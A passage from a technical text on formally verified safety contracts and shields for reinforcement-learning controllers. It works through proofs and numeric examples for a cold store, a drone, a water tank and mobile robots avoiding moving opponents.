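The precondition is `y ≤ L ∧ c = T_S ∧ T_S > 0`, so the agent decides immediately. Since no time remains before that decision, the forecast in J reduces to `y ≤ L`, which is part of the precondition. The invariant therefore holds at the start for any initial value of a.

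The proof that one pass through the loop preserves J starts with the agent. If a decision is due, the contract guarantees `y + (W − a)·T_S ≤ L` for the new action. The clock returns to 0, so this inequality is the forecast in J. The temperature has not changed yet, so y ≤ L still holds. If no decision is due, the agent's part of the program changes nothing.

Next, the physics runs for some time t, which cannot exceed T_S − c. The new temperature is y + (w − a)·t. The new forecast starts from this temperature and covers the remaining time:

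```
y + (w − a)·t + (W − a)·(T_S − c − t)
   =  y + (W − a)·(T_S − c)  −  (W − w)·t
```

The right-hand side is the old forecast minus a quantity that is never negative, because w is at most W. The new forecast is therefore at most L. If less heat enters during a minute than the engineer's assumed worst case, the new forecast is below L.

The last step is to show that the temperature itself is still within the limit. The temperature is at most y + (W − a)·t. If a is at least W, this bound is no higher than y, which was already within the limit. If a is smaller than W, the bound is no higher than the old forecast, because t is at most T_S − c. Together with the first two steps, this proves the store safe for runs of any length.

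### When the end of the interval is not enough

The contract for the cold store needs to check the temperature only at the end of the interval between two decisions, because the worst-case temperature either only rises or only falls during that interval. If it rises, it is highest at the end. If it falls, it is highest at the start, where the invariant already bounds it. The same holds for any quantity whose worst-case value changes monotonically between two decisions.

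A contract that checks only the end point of each control step can permit an unsafe action. Suppose a drone has to stay at least 10 metres above the ground, and the agent sets its vertical acceleration every 2 seconds. The drone is 11 metres up and descending at 4 metres per second when the agent chooses an upward acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. After t seconds, its height in metres is 11 − 4t + 2t². The drone drops below its limit, to 9 metres, after 1 second, but it is back at 11 metres after 2 seconds, so the contract would permit the action.

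The contract has to use the lowest point of the flight instead. For a height z, a vertical velocity v (negative during descent) and a constant acceleration a, the lowest height during the interval is

- z − v²/(2a), if v is negative, a is positive and the drone stops descending before the next decision, which means that −v/a is at most T_S;
- otherwise, the lower of the heights at the start and at the end.

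In the example, the formula gives 11 − 16/8 = 9 metres, and the contract correctly rejects the action. The invariant must likewise require the predicted height to be at least 10 metres throughout the remaining time, from now until T_S − c. For the cold store, the two conditions in J are a shorter form of the same requirement, because a straight line that is within the limit at both ends is within it everywhere between them.

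This mistake also occurs outside hand-written contracts. Takayama and colleagues note that one common type of safety filter, which corrects a controller's commands by solving a small optimisation problem, can fail to account for what happens between samples.

### Contracts that no action satisfies

Suspiciously, the proof for the cold store never uses the fact that the cooling unit is strong enough. The same proof works if A is 0.1 degrees per minute, half the rate at which heat can warm the store, and even if A is 0, which means that the store has no cooling.

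*Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* points out that a hybrid program can have no runs from a given state, and this happens here. Without cooling, the modelled store warms up until it is above 7 degrees at the moment of a decision. No action is permitted then, so time in the model stops, as the previous section described. The safety formula is vacuously true from that point because no runs are left that could violate it.

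The remedy is a second proof, which shows that a permitted action exists whenever the agent has to decide:

```
J ∧ c = T_S  →  ∃a C(o, a)
```

This formula includes the invariant J because J describes all the states the system can reach. In dL, the right-hand side can also be written as `⟨a := *; ?(C(o, a))⟩ true`. The diamond modality `⟨α⟩P` means that at least one run of α ends in a state where P is true, so the right-hand side is false exactly when the box modality becomes vacuous.

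For the cold store, the hardest case is a temperature of exactly L. The agent then has to cool at least as fast as heat can enter, so a permitted action exists in every reachable state if and only if A ≥ W. This is the missing condition on the cooling unit, and it belongs in the precondition. The proof also shows that full cooling is always permitted, so the system can fall back on it if the agent proposes an unsafe action.

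Two contracts that each permit some action can also leave the agent with none when both apply. The vaccines must not freeze, so suppose the store also has to stay at or above 2 degrees. The worst case for this limit is that no heat enters, which gives the additional contract y − a·T_S ≥ 2. The two contracts are compatible if the agent decides every 5 minutes, but not if it decides every hour. At 7 degrees, the upper limit then requires a cooling rate of at least 0.18 degrees per minute, in case heat inflow is at its maximum, while the lower limit allows at most 0.08, in case there is none. In general, the permitted band, here 6 degrees, has to be at least as wide as W·T_S, the uncertainty that can build up between two decisions. An engineer who only checks that each contract separately permits an action would miss this conflict.

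The drone has a different problem. Suppose it is 30 metres up and descending at 10 metres per second, and its maximum upward acceleration is 4 metres per second squared. If the agent chooses zero acceleration, the drone is at exactly 10 metres after 2 seconds. It has stayed within its limit throughout, so the contract permits the action. But it is still descending at 10 metres per second, and even at full thrust it needs another 12.5 metres to stop. No action can now keep it within its limit, and time in the model stops at this decision.

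Here the attempt to prove that an action exists fails, and the failure shows what is missing from the contract. The drone needs to keep enough height for braking. With B for the maximum upward acceleration, the stopping distance during descent is v²/(2B), and the contract should require

```
z − v²/(2B) ≥ 10
```

at every moment until the next decision (during ascent, the height alone counts). At 30 metres, the left-hand side is 17.5 metres, so the drone is still safe, but two seconds without thrust would reduce it to −2.5 metres. The stronger contract forbids that action. It also always leaves a way out, because at full thrust the drone loses height exactly as fast as its stopping distance shrinks, so the left-hand side stays constant until the descent ends.

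Sometimes no such reserve is possible because the environment can take it away. The Münster contract for a mobile robot allows the robot to stop if an opponent comes too close for it to maintain the required distance. The robot therefore always has a permitted action, but the theorem is weaker because it guarantees only that the robot either keeps its distance or stands still. The engineer has to decide whether standing still is safe enough.

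### Contracts that forbid too much

A correct worst-case bound can still make the agent nearly useless. On a quiet night with the door shut, heat might enter the cold store at only 0.02 degrees per minute. At 7.5 degrees, the store could then go 25 minutes without cooling. The contract still requires cooling of at least 0.1 degrees per minute, five times what is needed to hold the temperature, because the heat inflow could rise to 0.2 at any time. If the engineer chooses an even more cautious W, above the maximum cooling rate A, some states have no permitted action and the proof becomes vacuous.

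The method's developers acknowledge this problem. Their University of Münster project, *A Systematic Approach for Provably Correct Hybrid Systems that are Intelligent and Resilient* (2026–2029), starts from the observation that deductive verification often either ignores real-world uncertainties or relies on overly conservative assumptions. Other contract methods have the same problem. Takayama and colleagues require the planning layer to wait at least as long between commands as the faster layer needs to settle. In their case study of a battery combined with a supercapacitor, this condition was stricter than necessary when the controller could compensate for a known load in advance.

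The simplest remedy is to shorten the sample time T_S, since the safety margin in the cold store is W·T_S. With a decision every minute, the agent may leave the cooling off at temperatures up to 7.8 degrees instead of 7. The proof stays the same because it treats T_S as a symbol, but the agent may need retraining, and frequent switching wears out some machines.

More information about the environment helps too. If a locked door limits the heat entering the store to 0.05 degrees per minute, the contract can use this smaller bound whenever the door is locked, provided it stays locked until the next decision. A sensor that only reports a closed door is not enough, because somebody could open the door a second later.

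In some systems, the agent can limit the worst case through its own action. In the Münster model of a water distribution system, the agent chooses both the inflow and a cap on the supply. In the worst case, consumers use all the water the cap allows. The agent can reduce the danger by lowering the cap when the water level is low, so it does not always have to prepare for the highest conceivable demand.

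A more exact calculation of the physics can also reduce the margin. Suppose a store at 5 degrees stands in a hall at 25 degrees and, without cooling, warms each minute by 1 per cent of the current temperature difference. A straight-line forecast from the initial rate of 0.2 degrees per minute gives 17 degrees after an hour. The true value is about 14 degrees, because the warming slows as the difference shrinks. Over 5 minutes, the two forecasts differ by less than 0.03 degrees, so the exact calculation would hardly be worth the extra effort. It might be for longer intervals, but the exact formula contains an exponential function, which lies outside the arithmetic that the solver can always decide. An engineer can avoid the exponential by using a polynomial bound that lies between the exact curve and the straight line.

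The system can also learn the bound during operation. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets an expert write a model with unknown parameters and specify how the system should infer them from data at run time. In the cold store, one such parameter might be the quality of the insulation. The contract could start with a pessimistic value and relax as measurements accumulate. The method combines theorem proving with statistically sound inference, so its guarantee is probabilistic. The agent gains freedom, but the contract no longer guarantees that the store never exceeds 8 degrees, only that the probability of this is at most a stated value.

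## Water distribution: a proof worked through

Several of the Münster case studies concern a tank that supplies consumers with water. The model is based on a MathWorks tutorial for the Reinforcement Learning Toolbox, *Water Distribution System Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning*, in which a learning agent switches pumps on and off to save energy. The tutorial contains no safety proof. The Münster researchers made a small change to the design that allows a short proof that the tank never runs low.

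### The tank and its pumps

The tank in the tutorial has a base area of 40 square metres and a maximum level of 7 metres, so it holds 280 cubic metres. Up to three pumps fill it from a reservoir. One pump delivers 164 cubic metres per hour (m³/h), two deliver 279, and three deliver 344. The tutorial measures power consumption by the number of pumps running, so pumping a given volume of water takes the least energy when one pump runs alone for a long time.

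Expected demand follows a daily profile, from 28 m³/h at night to 450 m³/h at the morning peak, and the tutorial adds a random deviation of up to 25 m³/h in either direction. Average demand is 155 m³/h, which would empty a full tank in less than two hours with the pumps off.

Every 0.2 hours (12 minutes), the agent receives the current water level and chooses how many pumps to run. It loses one point of reward for each running pump and a further 10 points if the level is within 10 centimetres of the top or the bottom. The agent is a deep Q-network, meaning that a neural network estimates the future reward for each possible number of pumps, and the agent normally picks the number with the highest estimate.

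MathWorks tested the trained agent in 30 simulations of about four days each, with different initial levels and demands. Its total reward was consistently around −40, much better than that of a simple controller that chooses the number of pumps from the water level. (Pumping that much water should cost more than 400 points by the printed reward formula, so the simulated model presumably uses a different scale.)

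The result concerns energy, and a safety guarantee would be hard to add to this design. Demand can reach 475 m³/h at the morning peak, but the three pumps together deliver only 344 m³/h, so the tank level can fall by 3.3 metres per hour even with every pump running. If the agent has let the tank run low before the peak, it can no longer keep it from running dry. The agent also can't directly detect that the peak is coming, because it receives the tank level but not the time of day.

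In some states, therefore, no action would satisfy a contract that only restricts the pumps. This is the defect described in the previous section.

### Limiting the supply

In the Münster version, the agent also limits how much water can leave the tank. At each decision it chooses an inflow i and a supply limit sup, and consumers can then draw water at any rate d up to sup. If all rates are in metres of water level per hour, the level h follows h' = i − d. Dividing a flow in m³/h by the tank's area converts it to this unit, so one pump delivers 164/40 = 4.1 metres per hour.

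The safety property is that the level never falls below a minimum, h ≥ h_min. This is a case for the threshold pattern. In the worst case, consumers draw the full permitted amount from one decision to the next, which gives the contract

```
C:   h + (i − sup)·T_S ≥ h_min
```

The hybrid program for the whole system is then:

```
( if (c ≥ T_S) { i := *;  sup := *;
                 ?(0 ≤ i ∧ i ≤ i_max ∧ 0 ≤ sup ∧ sup ≤ sup_max);
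                 ?(h + (i − sup)·T_S ≥ h_min);
                 c := 0 };
  d := *;  ?(0 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ sup);
  {h' = i − d, c' = 1 & c ≤ T_S} )*
```

The first test contains the technical limits of the pumps and the supply line, and the second contains the contract. Demand gets a new value in every pass of the loop. Since the loop can restart at any moment, demand can change any number of times between two decisions, while i and sup stay fixed. Real demand may also vary smoothly, which the program does not model literally, but the argument still holds because the proof only uses the fact that consumers draw at most sup·t in t hours.

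The precondition is

```
h ≥ h_min ∧ c = T_S ∧ T_S > 0 ∧ i_max ≥ 0 ∧ sup_max ≥ 0
```

so the tank starts at an acceptable level and the agent decides immediately.

### The proof

The invariant has the same form as the one for the cold store. It combines the safety property with a forecast for the time left until the next decision:

```
J:   h ≥ h_min  ∧  h + (i − sup)·(T_S − c) ≥ h_min
```

Two of the three loop obligations have one-line proofs. The precondition implies J because c = T_S makes the product in the forecast zero, which reduces both parts of J to h ≥ h_min. J implies the postcondition because h ≥ h_min is one part of J.

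The remaining obligation is to prove that one pass through the loop preserves J. As in the cold store, the agent's decision preserves J because the forecast in J is exactly the contract once the clock is back at 0, and the level has not changed yet. The new demand also preserves J, because d does not occur in it.

Then water flows for some time t, which the evolution domain limits to at most T_S − c. The level becomes h + (i − d)·t. Putting this new level and the shorter remaining time into the forecast gives

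```
h + (i − d)·t + (i − sup)·(T_S − c − t)
   =  h + (i − sup)·(T_S − c)  +  (sup − d)·t
```

The first part of the right-hand side is the old forecast, which was at least h_min. The second part is never negative, because consumers cannot draw more than sup. The new forecast is therefore also at least h_min. Any water that consumers could have drawn but did not is still in the tank and raises the forecast.

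It remains to check the level itself. Since d is at most sup,

```
h + (i − d)·t  ≥  h + (i − sup)·t
```

The right-hand side is linear in t, so it is lowest at one end of the interval. It equals h at t = 0 and the old forecast at t = T_S − c, and both are at least h_min. This proves that the tank stays at or above its minimum level for runs of any length, any agent that keeps the contract, and any pattern of demand within the limit.

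### A permitted action always exists

As with the cold store, a second proof has to show that the agent is never left without a permitted action:

```
J ∧ c = T_S  →  ∃i ∃sup C
```

where i and sup also have to respect their technical limits. The choice i = 0 and sup = 0 always works. The contract then reduces to h ≥ h_min, which is part of J.

The water tank needs no minimum pump capacity, unlike the cold store, which needed a strong enough cooling unit. The theorem would hold even if the pumps delivered nothing, because the agent can close the supply before the water level reaches its minimum.

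The theorem guarantees a minimum water level but not that consumers receive water. An agent that shuts off the supply to consumers on the first day and never restores it still satisfies the contract. Whether cutting off consumers is an acceptable fallback depends on what the minimum level is for. If it is a reserve for firefighting, cutting off households for a while may be right, but a hospital might need a separate supply.

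The fallback also depends on the valve enforcing the limit. The proof uses d ≤ sup in both inequalities, so a valve that sticks open or a leak missing from the model would invalidate it.

### Adding the overflow limit

The tank must not overflow either. For this limit, the worst case is that nobody draws any water until the next decision, so the supply limit does not help. The additional contract is

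```
h + i·T_S ≤ h_max
```

and the invariant gains two parts, h ≤ h_max and h + i·(T_S − c) ≤ h_max. The proof runs as before with the direction reversed. After t hours, the new forecast equals the old one minus d·t, so it cannot have risen. The level is at most h + i·t, which is no higher than the old forecast, because i is not negative after the agent's first decision and t is at most T_S − c.

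The precondition must now also include h ≤ h_max. There is still always an action that satisfies both contracts, because the level stays constant when there is no inflow and no supply. The University of Münster has published a KeYmaera X proof for a water tank with a permitted range, and a separate one for the resilience of the water distribution system.

The two contracts together also limit how much water the agent can offer. By the overflow contract, h + i·T_S is at most h_max. By the contract for the minimum level, sup·T_S is at most h + i·T_S − h_min. It follows that

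```
sup·T_S  ≤  h_max − h_min
```

however strong the pumps are. The two temperature limits of the cold store led to the same kind of restriction.

### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented, except that the tank and the pumps come from the tutorial. Suppose the level is 3.0 metres, the minimum is 2.0 metres, and the agent decides once an hour. It wants to offer consumers 60 m³/h, which is 1.5 metres per hour over 40 square metres. The contract for the minimum level becomes

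```
3.0 + (i − 1.5)·1 ≥ 2.0
```

so the inflow has to be at least 0.5 metres per hour, or 20 m³/h. If the agent chooses exactly this inflow and consumers draw the full 60 m³/h, the level falls to 2.5 metres after half an hour and to exactly 2.0 metres after an hour. If consumers draw nothing during the first half hour, the level rises to 3.25 metres. The forecast for the end of the hour is then 2.75 metres.

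The overflow contract allows an inflow of at most 4 metres per hour, or 160 m³/h. An agent with continuously adjustable pumps could therefore choose any inflow from 20 to 160 m³/h, but the pumps in the tutorial cannot be adjusted this way. With all pumps off, the inflow is too low for a supply of 60 m³/h. One pump delivers 164 m³/h, which would raise the level to 7.1 metres if nobody used any water for an hour. The agent therefore has to leave the pumps off and lower its supply limit to 40 m³/h.

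With the tutorial's interval of 12 minutes, the agent has far more freedom. The table gives the highest supply limit that both contracts permit at a level of 3.0 metres.

| Pumps running | Inflow (m³/h) | Highest supply limit, deciding hourly (m³/h) | Highest supply limit, deciding every 12 minutes (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| 1 | 164 | not permitted, the tank could overflow | 364 |
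| 2 | 279 | not permitted | 479 |
| 3 | 344 | not permitted | 544 |

Because the permitted range is only 5 metres, the supply limit with hourly decisions could not exceed 200 m³/h at any water level, which is less than half of the morning peak. With decisions every 12 minutes, the limit could reach 1,000 m³/h, which is more than consumers ever want.

Even then, the contract doesn't require the agent to prepare for the morning peak. Suppose the tank is at its minimum of 2 metres when the peak begins. With all three pumps running, the agent may offer at most 344 m³/h, although consumers may want up to 475 m³/h. If the tank starts about 3 metres higher, the agent can meet the whole peak without restricting anyone (assuming demand changes linearly between hourly values). The agent is equally safe in both cases, but to be useful it also has to learn when to fill the tank. Filling it too early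 or with too many pumps wastes energy.

### Learning within the proved limits

The Münster group first combined the safety proof with a statistical study of performance in 2022, for a water distribution system whose pumps can fail. The agent learned to supply as much water as possible within a given energy budget. It reduced the inflow when demand was low and lowered the supply limit when pump failures required it. In *Shielded Learning for Resilience and Performance Based on Statistical Model Checking*, Adelt, Bruch and colleagues (2023) then combined a safety proof and a statistical study in Simulink, where they also modelled the failures and repairs.

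Statistical model checking estimates how likely a system is to satisfy a property. A computer simulates the system many times, with random demand and failures, and counts the runs in which the property holds. Suppose consumers get all the water they want in 9,600 of 10,000 simulated weeks. The estimated probability is then 96 per cent, with a margin of about 0.4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

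This only works if every choice in the model has a probability or a rule that settles it. The agent's choice of inflow and supply limit has neither at first, so a rule has to be learned before anyone can estimate how well it performs. Niehage, Hartmanns and Remke (2021), in *Learning optimal decisions for stochastic hybrid systems*, do this with Q-learning. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good action a is in state s. After each step, it corrects the estimate with the reward r it received and the best estimate for the next state s':

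```
Q(s, a)  :=  Q(s, a) + α·( r + γ·max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) )
```

Here the maximum is over the actions a' available in s', α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. The deep Q-network in the MathWorks tutorial estimates the same quantity with a neural network.

A simple table of estimates cannot have a row for every possible water level. Niehage and colleagues therefore give the learner a coarser version of the state, while the simulation still uses continuous values. For the tank, the learner might only distinguish bands of 20 centimetres. It would then treat 3.01 and 3.19 metres alike and might miss the best action for one of them. This simplification doesn't make the final estimate less accurate, because statistical model checking measures how the learned rule performs in the detailed simulation.

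The learner tries to maximise or minimise the probability that a run satisfies a formula in signal temporal logic, which describes how quantities behave over time. For the tank, such a formula could state that the supply limit stays above demand for the next four days. If a run earns one point for satisfying the formula and none otherwise, the average reward across runs is that probability. The researchers tested the technique in two case studies and compared it with existing analytical methods on a linear model. They report that it quickly finds near-optimal rules.

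Some of these rules are "prophetic", meaning they may use the outcomes of random events that have not happened yet, such as the time of the next pump failure. Such rules can show the best possible result, but a real controller does not have this knowledge.

Adelt and colleagues add the proved contract as a shield, which restricts the learner to safe actions. It makes sense to use the shield during learning as well as afterwards. If an agent trained without the shield learned to run the tank down before the morning peak, and the shield then blocked this, the agent would face situations for which it had not learned a good response. Performance estimates made without the shield would also no longer apply.

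### Why one guarantee is statistical and the other is not

In the 2023 study, the agent learns in a Simulink model where pumps fail and are repaired at random. For the proof, a hybrid contract replaces this model, and failures have no probabilities but can happen whenever the contract allows. The contract must allow every sequence of failures and repairs that the Simulink model can produce. The safety theorem then covers every simulated run, including those with extremely unlucky timing and those from early in training, when the agent still acts almost at random.

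Under the theorem, therefore, no run of the model leads to a low tank, which is a stronger guarantee than a low probability of one. The performance estimate is weaker. It comes from a finite sample, so it has a margin of error and a small chance of being wrong by more than that margin. It also depends on the assumed probabilities, so if the real pumps fail twice as often as in the simulation, consumers may run short much more often than estimated. The safety proof remains valid in that case as long as its worst-case assumptions still cover the failures. The estimate also applies to only one learned rule, so retraining the agent requires a new estimate.

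Blohm, Herber and Remke observe in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis for Safe and Resilient Intelligent Hybrid Systems* (2024) that contracts usually leave out all quantitative information. A proof that relies on such contracts cannot distinguish a pump that fails once in ten years from one that fails every day.

According to Blohm and colleagues, there is no established way to apply the obvious remedy, which is to put the probabilities into the contracts. Quantitative methods therefore typically have to analyse a large system as a whole, which is especially hard when it includes learning components.

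Their own plan starts with automatically translating Simulink diagrams into stochastic hybrid automata, which are state machines with differential equations and random events. A tool could then calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state instead of estimating it from simulations. By late 2024, they could translate some Simulink blocks by hand and were working on a tool to automate this. They had yet to add learning components.

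Researchers at the University of Münster are trying to make quantitative guarantees compositional, so that engineers can derive them for a whole system from its parts, as they already can with safety proofs. This requires models of uncertainty that work for both safety proofs and quantitative analysis. The researchers also want to break requirements for the whole system down into service levels, each of which is a range of permitted actions with the guarantees that hold for it. The German Research Foundation (DFG) is funding this work until 2029 through SApPHIRe, the project on provably correct hybrid systems. For the water tank, a successful method might let an engineer prove that the water level never falls below the minimum and also derive, from the reliability of each pump, how often consumers will have to accept a reduced supply.

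## Mobile robots: avoiding collisions with moving opponents

An agent that controls a water tank can always close the supply, after which nothing in the model can lower the level. A mobile robot has no equivalent safe action, because another machine can drive into it wherever it stops. The first system with a learning agent that the Münster group verified was such a robot. In *Formal Verification of Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems*, Herber, Adelt and Liebrenz (2021) outlined a plan to write minimum safety distances into the agent's contract. Adelt and colleagues published the full study the same year.

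### The robot and its opponent

The robot shares a factory floor with another moving machine, the opponent. It receives one goal after another, and its learning agent tries to reach each goal as fast as possible. A sensor reports the distance to the opponent. Every T_S seconds, the agent picks a speed and a direction, which the robot keeps until the next decision. The opponent may move in any direction at any speed up to a known maximum V, and it may change both at any moment. In outline, the hybrid program is:

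```
( s := ‖p_r − p_a‖;
  if (c ≥ T_S) { v_r := *;  ?(C(s, v_r));  c := 0 };
  v_a := *;  ?(‖v_a‖ ≤ V);
  {p_r' = v_r, p_a' = v_a, c' = 1 & c ≤ T_S} )*
```

The robot has position p_r and velocity v_r, and the opponent has position p_a and velocity v_a. All four are two-dimensional vectors. Double bars denote length, so ‖v_r‖ is the robot's speed, and s is the measured distance. Only the third line of the model describes the opponent's behaviour, so the opponent could be a careful forklift driver or a vehicle with a broken controller that heads straight for the robot.

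The property to prove is

```
v_r = 0  ∨  ‖p_r − p_a‖ > D
```

so at every moment the robot either stands still or is more than the required distance D away from the opponent.

### Why the robot may stand still

Adelt and colleagues call their result collision freedom, but the distance requirement alone is unprovable for this model. If the robot stands in a corner and the opponent drives at it, the distance falls to zero whatever the agent does. The box modality covers all runs, so one such run makes the formula false. The modeller could require the opponent to brake in time, but the theorem would then no longer cover opponents that fail to, such as an inattentive forklift driver.

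Robotics researchers call the weaker guarantee passive safety. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved it in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, along with three related guarantees:

| Guarantee | What the robot ensures | What the proof assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They never move |
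| Passive safety | It touches no obstacle while it is driving | They have a known maximum speed |
| Passive friendly safety | It also stops with enough room left for the obstacle to avoid it | They also have a known minimum braking power and maximum reaction time |
| Passive orientation safety | It is passively safe, except towards obstacles outside its field of view | They have a known maximum speed |

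Their formula for passive safety requires a positive distance whenever the robot's speed is not zero. The Münster property is the same requirement when D = 0.

A passively safe robot can still cause an accident, for example by stopping in a doorway just in front of a fast cart that can no longer brake in time. The collision would count as the cart's fault. Passive friendly safety rules this out by requiring the robot to leave the cart a distance of more than V²/(2b_o) + τ·V, where V is the cart's maximum speed, b_o its braking rate and τ its reaction time. For a cart with a top speed of 1 metre per second (m/s), a braking rate of 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, that is 0.7 metres. The proof is also harder, because it has to show with a diamond modality that the obstacle has at least one way to stop in time.

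A suitable D gives the opponent this room in the Münster model too. The robot is more than D away whenever it moves, so it is at least D away when it stops. With D = 0.8 metres, the driver of the cart in the example could brake in time.

### A contract from the closing speed

The contract is a case of the threshold pattern, with the distance as the safety-critical variable. In the worst case, robot and opponent drive straight at each other, so the distance shrinks at the sum of their speeds until the next decision. This gives

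```
C:   v_r = 0  ∨  s > D + T_S·(‖v_r‖ + V)
```

Standing still always satisfies C, so the agent never runs out of permitted actions. For the loop invariant, the remaining time again takes the place of the full sample time:

```
J:   c ≤ T_S  ∧
     ( v_r = 0  ∨  ‖p_r − p_a‖ > D + (T_S − c)·(‖v_r‖ + V) )
```

Unlike the cold store's invariant, J does not need the limit as a separate condition. The forecast only subtracts from the present distance, so if the forecast exceeds D, the present distance does too.

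As in the cold store, a new decision preserves J. So does the opponent's choice of velocity, since v_a does not occur in J. Then both machines move for some time t. If the robot stands still, it remains still and J holds. Otherwise, the triangle inequality bounds how fast the two can approach each other, whatever their directions:

```
‖p_r − p_a + (v_r − v_a)·t‖  ≥  ‖p_r − p_a‖ − (‖v_r‖ + V)·t
```

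The required distance on the right-hand side of J falls by exactly (‖v_r‖ + V)·t over the same time, because less time remains until the next decision. The inequality in J therefore still holds.

Suppose D is 0.8 metres, T_S is 0.5 seconds, and the opponent moves at up to 1 m/s. At a distance of 2.0 metres, the contract requires 2.0 > 0.8 + 0.5·(‖v_r‖ + 1), so the robot has to stay below 1.4 m/s. At 1.3 metres, the robot must stop, because the right-hand side is at least 1.3 at any speed.

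Suppose the agent chooses 1.2 m/s when the opponent is 2.0 metres away, and the two drive straight at each other. Half a second later, they are 0.9 metres apart and the robot stops. If the opponent keeps going, it hits the robot 0.9 seconds later (treating both as points). The theorem holds throughout this run, because the robot is standing still when the opponent comes closer than 0.8 metres.

### When the robot has to stop without need

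The sensor in this model reports only a distance, so the contract restricts the robot equally whether it drives toward the opponent or away from it. If the opponent is 1.3 metres directly behind the robot, driving away at 1.5 m/s would make the robot steadily safer, but the contract requires it to stop. An opponent that parks next to the robot can therefore keep it there forever. Passive safety allows this because it counts a stationary robot as safe.

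If the sensor also reported the opponent's position, the contract could use the direction of travel:

```
‖p_r − p_a + v_r·t‖ > D + V·t     for all t from 0 to T_S
```

The left-hand side is the robot's distance from the opponent's present position after t seconds, and V·t is how far the opponent can have moved by then. This version would allow the escape, but it is harder to check because it must hold over a whole interval rather than for one number. Herber and colleagues named this balance as an open problem when they presented the approach, since a contract has to be simple enough for the proof to scale and precise enough not to restrict the agent too much.

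Adelt and colleagues say the robot demonstrates that their method is practical, scalable and flexible. One factory robot is little evidence of scalability, but the proof gives some reason to expect it, because D, V and T_S are symbols rather than fixed numbers and a faster opponent therefore requires no new proof.

More opponents do not make the argument much harder either. The contract needs one inequality per opponent, and the reasoning above applies to each pair separately. Standing still satisfies all the inequalities, so the fallback still works. Mitsch and colleagues prove safety without listing the opponents. Before their robot can accelerate, the program picks an arbitrary obstacle position and tests the distance to it. The proof must hold for every possible position, so it covers the nearest obstacle, however many there are.

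The more opponents there are, the less freely the robot can move. In the example, the robot may not choose to move within 1.3 metres of an opponent, so each opponent blocks about 5.3 square metres. Ten opponents could block half of a 10-by-10-metre hall.

### Robots that need time to brake

The proof for the Münster model is correct, but the model lets the robot change its velocity instantly, which no real robot can do. At a distance of 3.0 metres, the contract in the example permits any speed below 3.4 m/s. If the robot drives at 3 m/s from that distance towards an opponent approaching at 1 m/s, they are 1.0 metre apart after half a second, and the contract requires the robot to stop. If it brakes at 2 m/s², the two collide about 0.27 seconds later, with the robot still moving at 2.5 m/s.

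A shorter sample time, which helped the cold store and the water tank, makes this problem worse. When the controller makes a decision every tenth of a second, the contract permits almost 4 m/s at a distance of 1.3 metres, where it previously required the robot to stop.

Mitsch and colleagues let the controller choose an acceleration instead, between full braking at rate b and a maximum A. They start from the dynamic window algorithm, an established method for steering mobile robots. It first keeps only the velocities from which the robot can still stop before the nearest obstacle, then picks the one that best serves the goal. Their safety proof leaves out the second step and shows that every velocity that passes the first is safe. The Münster proofs treat the learning agent in much the same way.

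For obstacles that stand still, their robot may accelerate only if

```
distance > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(A·T_S²/2 + T_S·v)
```

where v is the robot's present speed and T_S the longest time until it can react again. The first term is the braking distance from the present speed. The last bracket is the distance the robot covers during one interval at full acceleration. It counts once for the drive itself and A/b times more because the robot has to brake from a higher speed afterwards.

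A moving opponent also approaches while the robot is braking. Take a robot that keeps its speed v until the next decision and may then have to brake, which takes v/b seconds. The distance contract becomes

```
s > D + v·T_S + v²/(2b) + V·(T_S + v/b)
```

When this inequality does not hold, the robot must brake fully until it stands still. Full braking therefore replaces the command to stop at once as the action that is always permitted. The invariant must include a reserve for braking, much as the drone's did for descent. While the robot is moving, the distance must exceed D + v²/(2b) + V·v/b. During full braking, this reserve shrinks at the rate v + V, which is also the fastest the distance can shrink.

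The table lists the speed in m/s that the robot must stay below in the example, with perfect brakes and with brakes that decelerate it at 2 m/s².

| Distance | Perfect brakes, T_S = 0.5 s | Perfect brakes, T_S = 0.1 s | Real brakes, T_S = 0.5 s | Real brakes, T_S = 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | must stop | 4.0 | must brake | 0.5 |
| 2.0 m | 1.4 | 11.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3.0 m | 3.4 | 21.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

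For a slow robot with strong brakes, the simple contract with a somewhat larger D may be good enough. A fast or heavy robot needs the version with braking. Both versions assume that the sensor reports the exact distance and that the robot drives exactly as commanded.

### Learning agents that rely on each other

Treating every other machine as a possible attacker is sound, because the proof then holds no matter who controls those machines. But it can be far too cautious when the other machine is a robot under the same contract. Suppose two such robots, each with a top speed of 1 m/s, have stopped 1.3 metres apart. Each must assume the other could set off at full speed, so the contract forbids either from ever moving again.

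Teams of autonomous machines face such problems in practice. Mälardalen University's *When Machines Work Together* (2026) describes research that combines reinforcement learning with formal safety contracts to coordinate construction machines, because one might start loading before another is ready.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an example of two agents. Each chooses 0 or 1, and the outcome is unsafe only if both choose 1. An agent that must be safe whatever its teammate chooses can therefore never choose 1. For the two robots, 1 could mean driving at 0.9 m/s for half a second. If only one drives, they end up at least 0.85 metres apart, which is safe, but if both drive towards each other, only 0.4 metres remain. If the second robot guaranteed that it would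 stand still, the first could drive.

Adalat and colleagues turn such promises into contracts. Each agent receives an obligation, a formula in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events with words such as "always" and "next". A program checks before training whether a set of obligations, one per agent, works:

1. It checks that the obligations together imply the safety requirement for the whole team.
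2. It translates each obligation into a small automaton that enters a bad state as soon as the agent has irreparably broken its promise.
3. It combines these automata with a finite model of the environment and repeatedly deletes states. A state survives only if the program can give every agent a non-empty list of actions such that all combinations from these lists lead to surviving states.
4. If the initial state survives, the contract is certified, and each agent may use the actions on its own list.

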